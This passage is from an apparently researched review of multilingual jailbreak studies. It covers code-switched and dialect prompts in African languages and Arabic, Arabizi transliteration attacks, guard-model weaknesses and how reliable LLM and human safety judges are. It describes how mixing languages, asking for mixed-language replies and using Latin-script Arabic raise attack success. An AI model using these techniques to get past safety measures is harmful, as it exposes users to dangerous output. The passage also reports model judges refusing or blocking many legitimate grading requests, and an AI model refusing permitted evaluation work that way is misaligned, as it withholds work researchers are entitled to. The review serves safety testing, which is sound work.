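| Qwen 1.5 7B | 20.5% | 41.1% | 46.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.1% | 37.2% | 43.2% |
| Average | 14.2% | 26.0% | 30.4% |

Yoo and colleagues summarise this as 46.7% more successful attacks than in English, and the version published in 2025 repeats the figure. But in their table, the average attack success rate is 114% higher for mixed prompts than for English ones. The figure may come from the English average, which is 46.7% of the mixed average, or from Qwen's attack success rate on the mixed prompts, which is also 46.7%.

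The English rates look too high, however. Deng and colleagues found that an earlier version of GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unsafe responses to only 0.63% of the same English prompts, compared with 15.4% here. The grading is probably part of the reason. Yoo and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and let a response count as both a refusal and a successful attack, for instance if it apologized and then gave harmful details. When they tested GPT-4o itself, 99% of its English responses contained a refusal phrase, so nearly all of the "successful" English attacks on it did too. Under TukaBench's rules, which allow only one label per response, many of these would probably have counted as refusals.

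Mixing languages seems to have weakened refusals in these models. Averaged over the six, the share of responses with a refusal phrase fell from 97% for English prompts to 54% for code-switched ones. The share that showed the model had understood the prompt fell from 93% to 74%. Claude 3 Sonnet also refused less often, but its attack success rate rose only from 1.3% to 3.2%. Yoo and colleagues suspect that its training data included the prompts, most of which came from Anthropic's red-teaming data.

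They also varied how they made the prompts:

- **Number of languages.** They generated mixes of two, four, six, eight and ten languages, 160,965 prompts in all, and tested them on GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. Attack success rose with the number of languages. Even two-language mixes did better than prompts in one language, but only 9 of the 45 possible pairs include English, and only one of those is Swahili-English.
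- **Resource level.** With the number of languages fixed at six, attack success rose as the mix included more low-resource languages.
- **Translation.** When GPT-4o started from the English prompt alone and did its own translating, the average attack success rate fell from 30.4% to 26.2%, although models understood the prompts better. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the human translators used more slang, which hid the harmful intent.

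Larger models in the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families also gave fewer harmful responses than smaller ones.

In *Multilingual Blending*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the random method. They translated each word of 120 harmful English prompts into one of two to six languages, and kept only results that stayed close enough to the original when translated back into English. They also told the model to reply in the same mixture. The most effective mix, of Thai, Danish, Hungarian and Arabic, got unsafe responses from GPT-4o 40% of the time, while the English prompts never did. But a mix of just English and Chinese succeeded 4.2% of the time, which is only one more prompt than Chinese alone (3.3%).

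Much of the effect in the larger mixes came from instructing the model to mix languages in its reply. In three four-language combinations, GPT-4o's rate was between 27% and 31% when both the prompt and the reply were mixed, but between 10% and 16% when the model could reply in English. Ordinary users who mix languages usually don't ask for mixed replies. Song and colleagues also graded the replies with Perspective API, which scores text for traits such as insults and threats, so it may miss dangerous instructions that are politely worded.

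### English mixed into African languages

TukaBench's code-switched set is closer to how people write. Akinode and colleagues don't report its CMI, but the Yoruba example they print has four English words among about thirty, for a CMI of roughly 15. This example is less mixed than the average Yoruba clip in *AfriSwitch*.

The table compares three versions of the 343 locally written prompts. The last four columns are averages over Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba.

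| Model | Attack success, English | Attack success, African language alone | Attack success, mixed | Deflection, African language alone | Deflection, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 25.9% | 24.2% | 21.6% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.3% | 12.9% | 10.4% | 12.2% | 7.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 23.6% | 17.2% | 16.5% | 13.2% | 8.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7% | 28.9% | 21.6% | 29.1% | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.8% | 12.0% | 11.4% | 16.7% | 13.7% |
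| DeepSeek 3.2 | 22.2% | 18.5% | 19.2% | 26.2% | 17.1% |
| Average | 20.2% | 19.2% | 17.2% | 19.8% | 12.2% |

Adding English cut deflections in all six models, presumably because they understood more of the request. Attack success fell by an average of two percentage points, or about one without Haiku. The average refusal rate rose from 61% to 71%, close to the 73% for the English version, so better understanding led mostly to more refusals.

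The change was largest in Amharic, the language with the most deflections. Its average deflection rate across the six models fell from 35% to 19%, while attack success fell from 16% to 13%. A few English words may help a model understand enough of a prompt to respond, even if it reads the Amharic script poorly.

It's unclear whether isiXhosa belongs in these results. Akinode and colleagues write that they left it out of the code-switched set because they had no time to validate the prompts, yet their main results table has a column for it. They may have run the unvalidated prompts anyway. The averages above exclude isiXhosa. Including it would turn DeepSeek's small rise in attack success into a small fall, and all six models would then show a fall.

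A longer table in the appendix covers twelve models, including four of these six. Across the fourteen models in the two tables, deflection fell in twelve and attack success fell in ten. The large exceptions are hard to explain:

- **Gemini 3.1 Pro.** Its deflection rate fell from 60% to 9%, and its attack success rate rose from 2.7% to 26.8%. On English prompts from all three harmful sets, its attack success rate was only 2.1%. Better understanding can't easily explain why a mixture would be so much more effective than either language alone. A change in the test's settings, such as a different limit on response length, might.
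- **Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.5 27B.** Both deflected over 20 points more often when the prompts included English, which is the opposite of what better understanding should produce.
- **Gemma 4 31B.** Its attack success rate on mixed Swahili prompts was exactly zero, down from 19.5%, although the rate rose in four of the other five languages. If this is an error, Gemma's average rose by about 3 points instead of falling by 1.

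The average attack success rate over all fourteen models hardly changed because Gemini 3.1 Pro's rise offset the falls in other models. Native speakers checked the LLM judge's labels only for responses to unmixed prompts, so the judge's accuracy on responses to mixed prompts is unknown.

### Why the two studies differ

The studies use different baselines. Yoo and colleagues compared their mixed-language prompts with English, while Akinode and colleagues compared theirs with the African language alone, which models already understood less well than English. Compared with Javanese, a low-resource language, Yoo and colleagues' ten-language mix raised the average attack success rate by only about four percentage points.

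The baseline can't be the whole explanation, though, because TukaBench also has English versions of the same prompts, and mixing languages lowered the average attack success rate from 20.2% in English to 17.2%. But removing the prompts that GPT-5.2 trivially refused may have hidden some of the effect.

Newer models probably explain part of the difference too, but both studies tested GPT-4o. Attacks on it succeeded more often with code-switched prompts than with English ones in Yoo and colleagues' test (26.0% against 13.7%), but the rates were nearly the same in TukaBench (24.2% against 23.6%). Unless OpenAI changed GPT-4o a great deal between the two tests, the prompts and the grading must explain most of that contrast.

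The most important difference between prompts may be how much English they contain. In *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) played harmful requests to nine models that accept audio, using artificial speech in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The average attack success rate was 16.4% for requests in one language, 17.0% for English mixed with another language, and 20.9% for mixes of two languages without English. Ceccatelli and colleagues conclude that code-switching consistently weakens safety, but the 0.6-point rise for mixes with English is very small. In three of the nine models, the rate fell.

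Guard models also perform worse on code-switched prompts than on English ones. *PolyGuard* (2025) reports that a guard called Aegis-Defensive had an F1 score of 83.9 on English prompts, 80.4 on code-switched versions of the same prompts and 75.2 on full translations. On Yoo and colleagues' prompts, its score fell from about 91 in English to 81 with code-switching. *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity* (2024) also found that mixing one other language into English made guards detect less.

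However, including some English in a prompt doesn't always keep a model safe. In *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) mixed English with each of ten languages, none of them sub-Saharan, in prompts that were 40% English and 60% the other language. On general harmful prompts, the average attack success rate rose from 9% to 68% for Phi-4B, from 18% to 72% for Mistral 7B and from 28% to 49% for Llama 3.1 8B. Among the TukaBench models, only Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rise close to this large, and that rise is unexplained.

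All three are small open models, and Yoo and colleagues had already found that smaller models handle mixing worse. The study also reports odd rates for a second set of only about 30 prompts per culture, such as 56.21%, which 30 responses can't produce. Even so, the study is a reason not to assume that TukaBench's results apply to the small models that African developers often build on.

Banerjee and colleagues also offer an explanation. They estimated how much each word of a prompt influenced the response, and found that harmful words often lost influence after mixing. In one Hindi-English example, the influence score of the word for damage fell from 0.92 in English to 0.33 in Hindi. If this is the cause, the effect of mixing should depend on which words stay in English. In TukaBench's printed Yoruba example, the verb that makes the request harmful is in English, so a model could recognise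 the danger without understanding much Yoruba. Researchers could test the explanation by comparing two versions of each mixed prompt, one with the harmful word in English and one with it in the African language.

### The missing experiment

Recent research on natural code-switching in Africa has mostly dealt with speech recognition. The best of five systems that Ashungafac and colleagues tested got about 36% of words wrong on average, and no system got fewer than 24% wrong in any language. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested English-Yoruba speech and found a distinct kind of failure where speakers switch languages, which the overall error rate does not show. A voice assistant that transcribes speech before responding could therefore lose the one word that shows a request is dangerous, though neither study tested refusals.

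There also seems to be no published safety test for Sheng, an urban Kenyan way of speaking that draws on Swahili, English and other Kenyan languages. Sheng has its own slang, so it would be hard to produce by swapping words between a Swahili sentence and its English translation. Sheng speakers would need to write the test prompts.

An experiment that compared the same requests in English, an African language and a natural mixture of the two on current models would settle most of these questions. TukaBench comes close. A better version would have several bilingual people per language write the mixed prompts from scratch and native speakers grade the responses. It would report the CMI and switch points so that readers could compare the prompts with real speech. It would also compare the results for each request across all three versions, not only the averages.

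A controlled test would also need more prompts. With 343 per language, a test that compares only overall rates could easily miss a real difference smaller than about nine percentage points in a single model and language. Reliably detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would take about 1,100 prompts per version, or fewer if the researchers compare the versions request by request.

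## Dialects, creoles and spelling: what the tests cover and miss

A prompt labelled "Yoruba" could be in the standard language of newspapers or in a regional dialect, with all its tone marks or none. The label doesn't show which, and the prompt's writer, the model and the judge may each work best in a different variety. A model may deflect a dialect prompt that it would have refused in the standard language, and a judge who knows only the standard language may mislabel the response.

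### Two ways of writing Nigerian Pidgin

Nigerian Pidgin has about 120 million speakers but no standard spelling. *Modeling Orthographic Variation Improves NLP Performance for Nigerian Pidgin* (2024) notes that people who write without a common spelling mostly try to match the sound of each word. Adelani, Shode and colleagues (2024), in *Does Generative AI speak Nigerian-Pidgin?*, compared two written forms found online. The BBC's Pidgin news service writes for readers across West Africa and stays close to English, while volunteers on the Nigerian Pidgin Wikipedia try to write as Nigerians speak. "Two persons in the car were injured" comes out as follows:

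- BBC style: *Two pesin in di car dey injured.*
- Wikipedia style: *Na wund di two pesin get for di moto.*

GPT-4o translated the BBC style into English much better than the Wikipedia style. On BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a machine translation matches a human one, it scored 65.5 for BBC-style sentences and 43.5 for Wikipedia-style versions of the same sentences. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because a translator had produced the BBC-style versions from the English sentences. On original BBC sentences, which covered different subjects, GPT-4o still scored 59.3.

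GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 also tended to write Pidgin in BBC style, even when given five Wikipedia-style examples. Adelani and colleagues attribute this to the larger amount of BBC-style text online. A red team that uses a model to draft its Pidgin prompts will therefore probably get BBC style, which educated Nigerians who also read English tend to favour. People who depend on Pidgin may write it in ways the test didn't cover. Qwen3 32B's high comprehension rate in Pidgin, for example, might not hold for Wikipedia-style prompts.

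Wikipedia style also differs somewhat from everyday writing because the volunteers are trying to standardise it. They may write about sensitive topics such as health only by translating from a language like English, which would leave models with little original text in this style on some of the subjects that matter most for safety.

The two Pidgin sentences about the car share only three of their 12 distinct words (25%), so a duplicate filter that counts shared words would treat them as separate attacks. The BBC-style version shares more with the English sentence, four of ten distinct words (40%), and a crude language check might classify it as English. Zindi's filter, which compared meanings, might discard one of the Pidgin versions as a duplicate.

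### Regional Yoruba

Linguists count between 12 and 26 dialects of Yoruba. For *Voices Unheard*, Ahia, Aremu and colleagues (2024) hired native-speaking linguists and translators to rewrite 1,506 standard Yoruba sentences in the Ife, Ijebu and Ilaje dialects. Even very common words differ. The word for "they", written here without tone marks, is *awon* in standard Yoruba, *ighon* in Ife and *aghan* in Ilaje.

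Google Translate's BLEU score for translation into English was 43.5 for standard Yoruba, 18.2 for Ijebu, 17.2 for Ife and 12.7 for Ilaje. A reviewer who relied on Google Translate to read Ilaje prompts would often misunderstand them. Narrowing the gap may take fairly little data, as about 800 training sentences per dialect raised a small open translation model's score by an average of 14 points.

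These systems are from 2024, and today's chatbots may do better. But a high score in Yoruba, like the one Anthropic reports for Claude Fable 5.2, does not show that a model understands Ilaje. The problem is probably greatest for voice assistants, because many people who speak a dialect write in the standard language. The best of the three speech recognisers that Ahia and colleagues tested had a word error rate of 73% in standard Yoruba and about 84% to 85% in Ife and Ilaje.

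### Fulfulde and Pulaar

Zindi's contest listed Fulfulde and Pulaar as separate languages. *Kallaama* (2024), which describes a Senegalese speech dataset, treats Pulaar as Senegal's variety of Fulfulde, a group with nearly 30 million speakers in about 20 countries. *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (2026) uses Pulaar, Fula and Fulfulde as names for one language. A Senegalese participant would probably have chosen Pulaar and a Nigerian participant Fulfulde, but a Guinean could reasonably have chosen either.

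Labelling a prompt "Pulaar" or "Fulfulde" does not guarantee that a judge can read it. *Kallaama* reports that Pulaar speakers from different parts of Senegal do not always understand each other. *Multilingual training set selection for ASR in under-resourced Malian languages* (van der Westhuizen et al., 2021) describes Fulfulde as a chain of mutually intelligible dialects. Both could be right if neighbours understand each other but people at opposite ends of the chain do not. In Mali, people write the Maasina variety in the Arabic, Latin and Adlam alphabets, and none is the accepted standard.

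### Tone marks and informal spelling

Yoruba uses accents for tone and dots under letters for certain sounds. *Yo-ByT5* (2026) cites a count of about a million words, 85% of which carried such marks. Without them, 32% of distinct word forms have at least two valid readings. For example, *The Effect of Domain and Diacritics in Yorùbá-English Neural Machine Translation* (2021) lists five words that all become *ede*: language, crayfish, trap, balcony and the name of a town.

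*Attentive Sequence-to-Sequence Learning for Diacritic Restoration of Yorùbá Language Text* (2018) noted that most people leave out diacritics when they type Yorùbá. Many news sites leave them out too. A prompt that a linguist has corrected may therefore look quite different from one written by an ordinary user.

It's unclear whether models understand Yorùbá better with or without diacritics. *Yo-ByT5* argues that missing diacritics severely harm later language tasks. But *The Challenge of Diacritics in Yorùbá Embeddings* (2020) found that embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, matched human judgements of word similarity better when they came from text without diacritics. Neither study measured refusals. In principle, missing diacritics could cause a filter to mistake a harmful word for a harmless one, or the reverse.

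Software can also remove or change the marks. Ahia and colleagues found that the speech recogniser Whisper left them out of its Yoruba transcriptions. In *Sometin Beta Pass Notin* (2026), one model's error rate on a Yoruba test more than doubled when wrong marks counted as errors, although the increase was smaller on other recordings.

A duplicate filter that compares characters will treat copies of a prompt with and without diacritics as different. Stripping the diacritics first solves that but leaves the five meanings of *ede* with the same spelling. If Zindi's evaluator did mishandle special characters, as Joseph Gitau complained, correctly spelled Yoruba may have been at a disadvantage too.

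Young Arabic speakers often text in Latin letters, a style called Arabizi, and a language check built for Arabic script could reject their prompts. *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi* (2024) found that GPT-4 sometimes gave unsafe answers to requests written in Latin script after refusing the same requests in Arabic script.

### Safety tests across Arabic dialects

For regional Yoruba, Fula and the two written forms of Pidgin, there seem to be only results on general language tasks, mostly translation and speech recognition. The direct safety tests that include African dialects are in Arabic.

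The largest matched test is by Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *SalamahBench*. They gathered 8,270 harmful prompts from existing datasets, put them all into standard Arabic, and had Gemini 3.5 Flash translate each into Egyptian, Moroccan, Saudi, Syrian and Lebanese Arabic. A guard model, Qwen3Guard, graded the responses. The table gives attack success rates for three models built for Arabic, averaged over 11 categories of harm.

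| Model | Standard Arabic | Egyptian | Moroccan | Average of five dialects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 (7B) | 7.4% | 5.8% | 8.3% | 6.6% |
| Fanar 2 (27B) | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.5% | 12.9% |
| Karnak 1 (41B) | 21.5% | 24.8% | 25.9% | 25.4% |

Only Karnak was clearly less safe in both African dialects. ALLaM was slightly safer in Egyptian. It was less safe in Moroccan, and Fanar was less safe in both dialects, but chance could explain these differences. Safety varied much more between models than between dialects.

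A general-purpose model, Qwen 3.8 27B, gave harmful responses to 1.4% of all prompts in standard Arabic, 2.5% in Egyptian and 3.6% in Moroccan. Averaged over categories, its rate rose from 1.3% in standard Arabic to between 3.4% and 5.9% in the dialects. More than half of that rise came from the intellectual property category (requests to infringe copyrights, trademarks or patents). Karnak's results are more worrying because its rate of harmful responses to prompts about weapons of mass destruction rose from 42.9% in standard Arabic to 50.6% in Egyptian and 51.5% in Moroccan.

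The grading is unlikely to explain these shifts. Human annotators identified 98% of 1,440 sampled responses from the three Arabic models as standard Arabic, so the guard was nearly always grading the same variety, whatever the dialect of the prompt. The prompts are a bigger concern because native speakers had checked only 120 of the translations, all of them Egyptian. The Moroccan figures may therefore partly reflect how well Gemini writes Moroccan Arabic. Abdelnasser and colleagues also did not measure whether the models understood the prompts, so ALLaM's lower rate in Egyptian could mean better refusals or poorer comprehension.

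Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write the 24,051 prompts in *ArabicDialectSafety*, including 2,393 in Moroccan, 2,264 in Egyptian and 984 in Algerian Arabic. They ran 500 of the prompts on seven models and found unsafe response rates from 0.2% for Qwen3.6-plus to 4.6% for GPT-4o-mini. Their LLM judge tended to miss unsafe responses, so the true rates are probably higher. They did not break these rates down by dialect, and a proportional sample would have included only about 20 Algerian prompts.

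They did report results by dialect for MARBERTv2, a text classifier they trained to separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. Its F1 score was 0.85 in Moroccan, 0.95 in Algerian and 0.96 in both Egyptian and standard Arabic. The Algerian task was easier than it looks, because all the Algerian prompts about adult content are safe and all the others are unsafe, so a classifier could get a perfect score just by detecting the topic. Standard Arabic is a fairer comparison for Moroccan. In both, the classifier had to separate safe and unsafe prompts about self-harm, harassment and harming others, so it does seem to be weaker in Moroccan.

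Prompt style can matter far more than these dialect differences. In *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS*, Abed, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 801 human-written prompts using eight attack strategies, and most of the models failed on about half of the prompts. The benchmark's reference answers are all in standard Arabic, so they offer little guidance on what a good response in Moroccan or Egyptian Arabic would look like.

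### Dialect tests outside Africa

Results from other regions also suggest that dialect alone does not reliably get past a chatbot's safeguards. Xu (2026), in *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?*, translated 50 harmful prompts into Shanghainese and Cantonese. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner gave harmful responses to at most 4% of them, compared with at most 2% in English.

Filters seem to be more sensitive to dialect. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to rewrite 4,616 image prompts in five dialects of English, then ran them through filters for image generators. One filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. OpenAI's moderation tool instead missed more harmful prompts in some dialects. It caught 30.0% of them in standard English, but about three percentage points fewer in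 African American English and five fewer in Jamaican English. In a smaller test, it also missed more harmful prompts in Egyptian Arabic than in standard Arabic.

Any unfamiliar text, not just dialect, might cause a filter to make errors, so Kim and colleagues added a control. They put random typos into each standard prompt until it differed from the original as much as the dialect version did, as measured by a language encoder. After subtracting the effect of the typos, they still found differences of up to 28 percentage points.

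Models tend to reply in the standard variety in English as well as Arabic. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six open-weight models favoured standard American English even when the user wrote in African American English. The study did not test safety, but it suggests that a red team can't assume a model understood the dialect just because it replied fluently in the standard variety.

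### What a dataset should record

Researchers have already lost useful data because dialect labels were missing. People wrote the prompts in an earlier dataset, AraSafe, in several varieties of Arabic, but the dataset did not record which variety each prompt used. Abdelnasser and colleagues therefore converted all the prompts to standard Arabic and had Gemini translate them back into dialects, which replaced the human-written dialect with machine translations.

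A red-team dataset should record at least the following for each prompt:

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Variety | The writer's own name for it, plus a standard name |
| Region | Where the writer learned it, to the level of a state or province |
| Spelling | The alphabet, the use of tone marks, and the text exactly as typed |
| Writer's background | First language, other languages, and how often they write this variety |
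| Origin | Whether someone wrote it from scratch, translated it or corrected a machine's draft |

The organisers should keep the original text even if they clean up the spelling for their filters. They should also record the language variety of each response and the varieties each judge reads well. In a small community, region and background together could identify a writer, so public versions of the data may need broader categories.

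### A matched dialect test

A good test would change only the language variety and keep the request the same. The organisers could describe each request in plain terms and have at least two native speakers per variety write it as they would type it on a phone. Translating a finished prompt is cheaper, but translations tend to follow the original wording. Other speakers would then check that the versions match in meaning and bluntness. Adding a version in the standard language with random typos, as in Kim and colleagues' study, would separate the effect of dialect from that of unfamiliar spelling.

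Judges who can read the language variety should label both harm and comprehension. If an LLM does the grading, its labels should also be checked. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2024) proposes measuring whether they match human labels and whether they stay the same when only the dialect changes.

The researchers should then compare results request by request. In SalamahBench, for example, Fanar responded harmfully to 34 intellectual-property requests only in Saudi Arabic and to 14 only in standard Arabic. Requests with the same result in both varieties don't show the direction of the change, so the evidence is the difference between 34 and 14. If dialect made the response harmful for 10% of requests in a new test and harmless for another 5%, about 470 requests would usually be enough to detect the net rise of five percentage points. Comparing only overall rates would require more than twice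 as many.

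## How reliable the safety labels are

Attack success rates depend on a person or model labelling the responses correctly. Native speakers can agree closely when they have clear guidelines. LLM judges are much cheaper, but in six African languages they matched the native speakers' majority label only about two thirds of the time. That error rate can exceed the differences between languages that a test is meant to measure.

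### Four labels that are easy to confuse

Suppose a tester asks a model in Hausa for a text message that pretends to come from a bank, and the model replies with a recipe for soup. This exchange can be given four separate labels: the prompt is harmful, its category is fraud, the response gives no harmful help, and the model did not understand the prompt. Projects assign these labels in different ways.

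| Label | Zindi's contest | AfriGuard | TukaBench | Yoruba and Pidgin study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the prompt harmful? | Attacker, then LLM judges | Three native speakers | Set by the researchers | Set by the researchers |
| Which category of harm? | Attacker, then LLM judges | Three native speakers and a coordinator | Researchers | Researchers |
| Did the model fail? | Attacker, then LLM judges | LLM judge | LLM judge | Two native speakers |
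| Did it understand? | No separate label | LLM judge, as part of response quality | LLM judge, through the "deflected" label | Two native speakers |

High agreement on one label is no evidence of high agreement on the others. Annotators may agree about nearly every prompt but disagree about the model's responses, because prompts are usually short and written to be clear, while responses can be long, evasive or garbled.

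### Cohen's kappa

Two labellers who guess will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the share of items on which the labellers agree, and *P*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose Halima and Musa label the same 100 responses. Each marks 20 as harmful, with 14 in common. They also agree that 74 are harmless, so they agree on 88%. By chance, both would choose "harmful" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and "harmless" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), for a total of 68%. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.63.

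Kappa can be low even when people rarely disagree. If Halima and Musa each mark five of 100 responses as harmful and have two of them in common, they agree on 94% of the responses, but kappa is only 0.37. This is because kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance, which is high when both people label nearly everything harmless.

In their study of Yoruba and Pidgin, Anyanwu and colleagues required a kappa of at least 0.60 and report values from 0.64 to 1.00. The perfect scores for refusals are weak evidence of reliability, because software flagged likely refusals before the labellers confirmed them. For harm, the lowest value was 0.66, for Qwen3 32B in Yoruba. The labellers may still have agreed on almost every response, since a single disagreement in 120 would produce this value if one labeller marked two responses as harmful and the other marked only one of them.

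When a pair disagreed, a third person assigned the final score. This changed 341 of the 6,480 labels for harm, helpfulness and comprehension, or about 5%. The pairs disagreed about harm in 2.5% of Yoruba responses, 4.4% of English ones and 4.7% of Pidgin ones. These disagreements are too rare to explain the 23-point rise in GPT-4o Mini's attack success rate in Yoruba.

But two people can agree and both be wrong. The labellers had a kappa of 0.70 on whether GPT-4o Mini understood the English prompts, yet their labels imply it understood only half of them. Each kappa also compares only people labelling the same language. If both Pidgin labellers were stricter than both English ones, each pair could have a high kappa and the comparison between the languages would still be biased. Having some bilingual people label responses in both languages would reveal the difference in strictness.

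### AfriGuard's near-perfect agreement

Azime and colleagues built *AfriGuard*, released in October 2026, to test whether models can recognise unsafe prompts, name the type of harm and respond properly. It covers English and ten African languages, with about 2,000 prompts for each African language. A language model wrote the prompts and people checked them, partly to reduce how much disturbing material people had to read and write.

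The team drew up ten categories of harm from JailbreakBench, the usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, and African work on AI governance. It then used Grok 3 to generate about 500 scenarios per language, set in countries where people speak it. The team chose Grok 3 because other models sometimes refused to write about sensitive subjects or had too little information about current conditions. Three native speakers rated each scenario for plausibility and cultural authenticity. Nearly all passed, except in Wolof, where about 15% of the ratings were poor.

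For each scenario, Grok 3 wrote two safe prompts and two unsafe ones. In a scenario about fake charities in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the safe prompts include a question about how to register a charity legally, and the unsafe ones include a request for a fraudulent appeal for donations. Three paid native speakers independently labelled each prompt safe or unsafe. They also picked its most obvious category of harm, with an expert coordinator joining the majority vote. Google Translate then produced the African-language versions, which native speakers corrected. This order suggests that people labelled the English prompts and only later checked that the translations kept the intent.

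| Language | Kappa, safe or unsafe | Kappa, category |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.975 | 0.964 |
| Hausa | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Igbo | 0.952 | 0.994 |
| Oromo | 0.947 | 0.924 |
| Shona | 0.996 | 0.960 |
| Swahili | 0.987 | 0.985 |
| Twi | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Wolof | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Yoruba | 1.000 | 0.957 |
| Zulu | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Average | 0.985 | 0.977 |

These scores are very high. In Wolof, three people apparently chose the same category, out of ten, for every one of nearly 2,000 prompts. One reason is that the table shows agreement after a review. Where agreement was low, the team told the labellers so and asked them to check their work, without saying which prompts they disagreed on. Azime and colleagues do not give the scores from before the review. The prompts also made the task easier, because Grok 3 was instructed to write either benign requests or "highly dangerous or illegal" ones,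 with nothing in between.

The labellers may have had extra information too. The safe question about registering a charity is categorised as "Criminal Activity & Exploitation", and the majority of the labellers agreed. They seem unlikely to have reached that label from the question alone, so they probably saw the fraud scenario or the category that Grok 3 had started from.

This affects one of the study's main findings, that every model scored below 60% F1 on categories. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored highest, at about 59%. The models were given only the prompt. If the category test included the safe prompts, as the team's later fine-tuning tests did, models had to assign a category of harm to harmless questions. Some of the gap between people and models is therefore probably due to differences in the information they had.

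The categories also overlap. In the African languages, Claude Opus 5 reached 85% F1 on intellectual property, but no model got above 17% on "ethical and moral risk" or 33% on "systemic risks". "Ethical and moral risk" covers manipulation and deception that may be legal, but political manipulation has its own category. A model could understand a prompt about misleading voters and still not pick its assigned label. Models did far better at separating safe prompts from unsafe ones. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, a fairly small model adapted to African languages, averaged 90.6% on this task.

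### LLM judges compared with native speakers

TukaBench tests the judges more strictly, because people labelled the responses without starting from the judge's answer. Akinode and colleagues took five models' responses to the same 50 prompts in six languages, 1,500 responses in all. Three native speakers per language labelled each response as refused, jailbroken or deflected, for $0.20 per label. The table shows how often each LLM judge matched the speakers' majority label.

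| Language | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.5 | Claude Opus 5 | Responses that people labelled as refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 79.8% | 75.3% | 72.0% | 61.6% |
| Hausa | 69.5% | 75.7% | 73.6% | 42.8% |
| Chichewa | 66.1% | 71.2% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Yoruba | 60.6% | 67.3% | 69.0% | 26.8% |
| Igbo | 57.8% | 64.7% | 67.1% | 26.8% |
| Amharic | 57.0% | 62.6% | 60.1% | 15.2% |
| All six | 65.1% | 69.5% | 68.2% | 34.9% |

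The newer judges were only slightly better than GPT-4.1 overall, and they were worse in Swahili. Akinode and colleagues attribute the differences between languages to resource level and, for Amharic, to its script. The share of refusals (last column) may also matter, because GPT-4.1's agreement falls as that share falls, and refusals are usually the easiest responses to recognise.

These percentages are raw agreement, not corrected for chance, so they overstate the judges' reliability in Amharic. People labelled most of the Amharic responses as deflections, so a program that always answered "deflected" would have matched them at least 57% of the time, which is as good as GPT-4.1.

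GPT-4.1 also seems to have missed a lot of harm. For the four models with published results from both human labellers and GPT-4.1 (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Grok 3 and DeepSeek 3.2), people labelled 36% of the sampled responses as harmful and 31% as refusals. On any of the full prompt sets in the same languages, GPT-4.1 labelled at most 24% as harmful and at least 56% as refusals. The 50 sampled prompts may have been unusually effective. If they were typical, TukaBench's attack success rates in African languages are too low, and more of the lost refusals turned into harmful responses than its main results show. People didn't check the English labels, so it's unclear whether GPT-4.1 missed as much harm in English.

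The comparison somewhat favored the native speakers, who saw the English source of each prompt, while GPT-4.1's instructions contained only the African-language version. Giving GPT-4.1 both versions would be easy to try.

*AfriGuard* reports much better results for its own judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. Reviewers accepted 92% to 95% of its labels in Amharic, 94% to 96% in Swahili and 87% to 90% in Yoruba. The model is newer and may well be a better judge. But the reviewers saw each label first and then said whether they agreed, and people tend to accept a plausible answer they are shown. Running GPT-5.6 Sol on TukaBench's 1,500 responses would show how much of the improvement is real.

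Some models fail to return many of the judgements they are asked for. When Azime and colleagues tried Claude Fable 5 as a judge, 63% of its judgements on unsafe English prompts failed or were blocked, as did 71% on unsafe African-language prompts. The figures were 5% and 36% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and about 0.1% in both cases for GPT-5.6 Sol. A team that silently drops the missing judgements will probably lose the most dangerous responses first, and with a judge like Gemini it will lose many more of them in African languages than in English.

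Judges can also be too harsh. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), which tested language tutoring rather than safety, GPT-5.2 mostly gave lower scores than native speakers did, and the discrepancies were larger in Yoruba and Zulu than in Amharic, Somali or Oromo. Many studies never check the judge in each language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes studies that relied on a judge's record in English or reported one figure for several languages pooled together. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) recommends checking the judge in each language before relying on it, which is more sensible than leaving the harder languages out.

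### How judge errors change a measured rate

A judge can label a harmful response harmless or a harmless response harmful. Its *sensitivity* is the share of harmful responses that it labels harmful, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless responses that it labels harmless. Suppose a model gives harmful responses to 100 of 1,000 prompts, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85% (the numbers are invented).

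| | Judge says harmful | Judge says harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless responses | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| Total | 215 | 785 | 1,000 |

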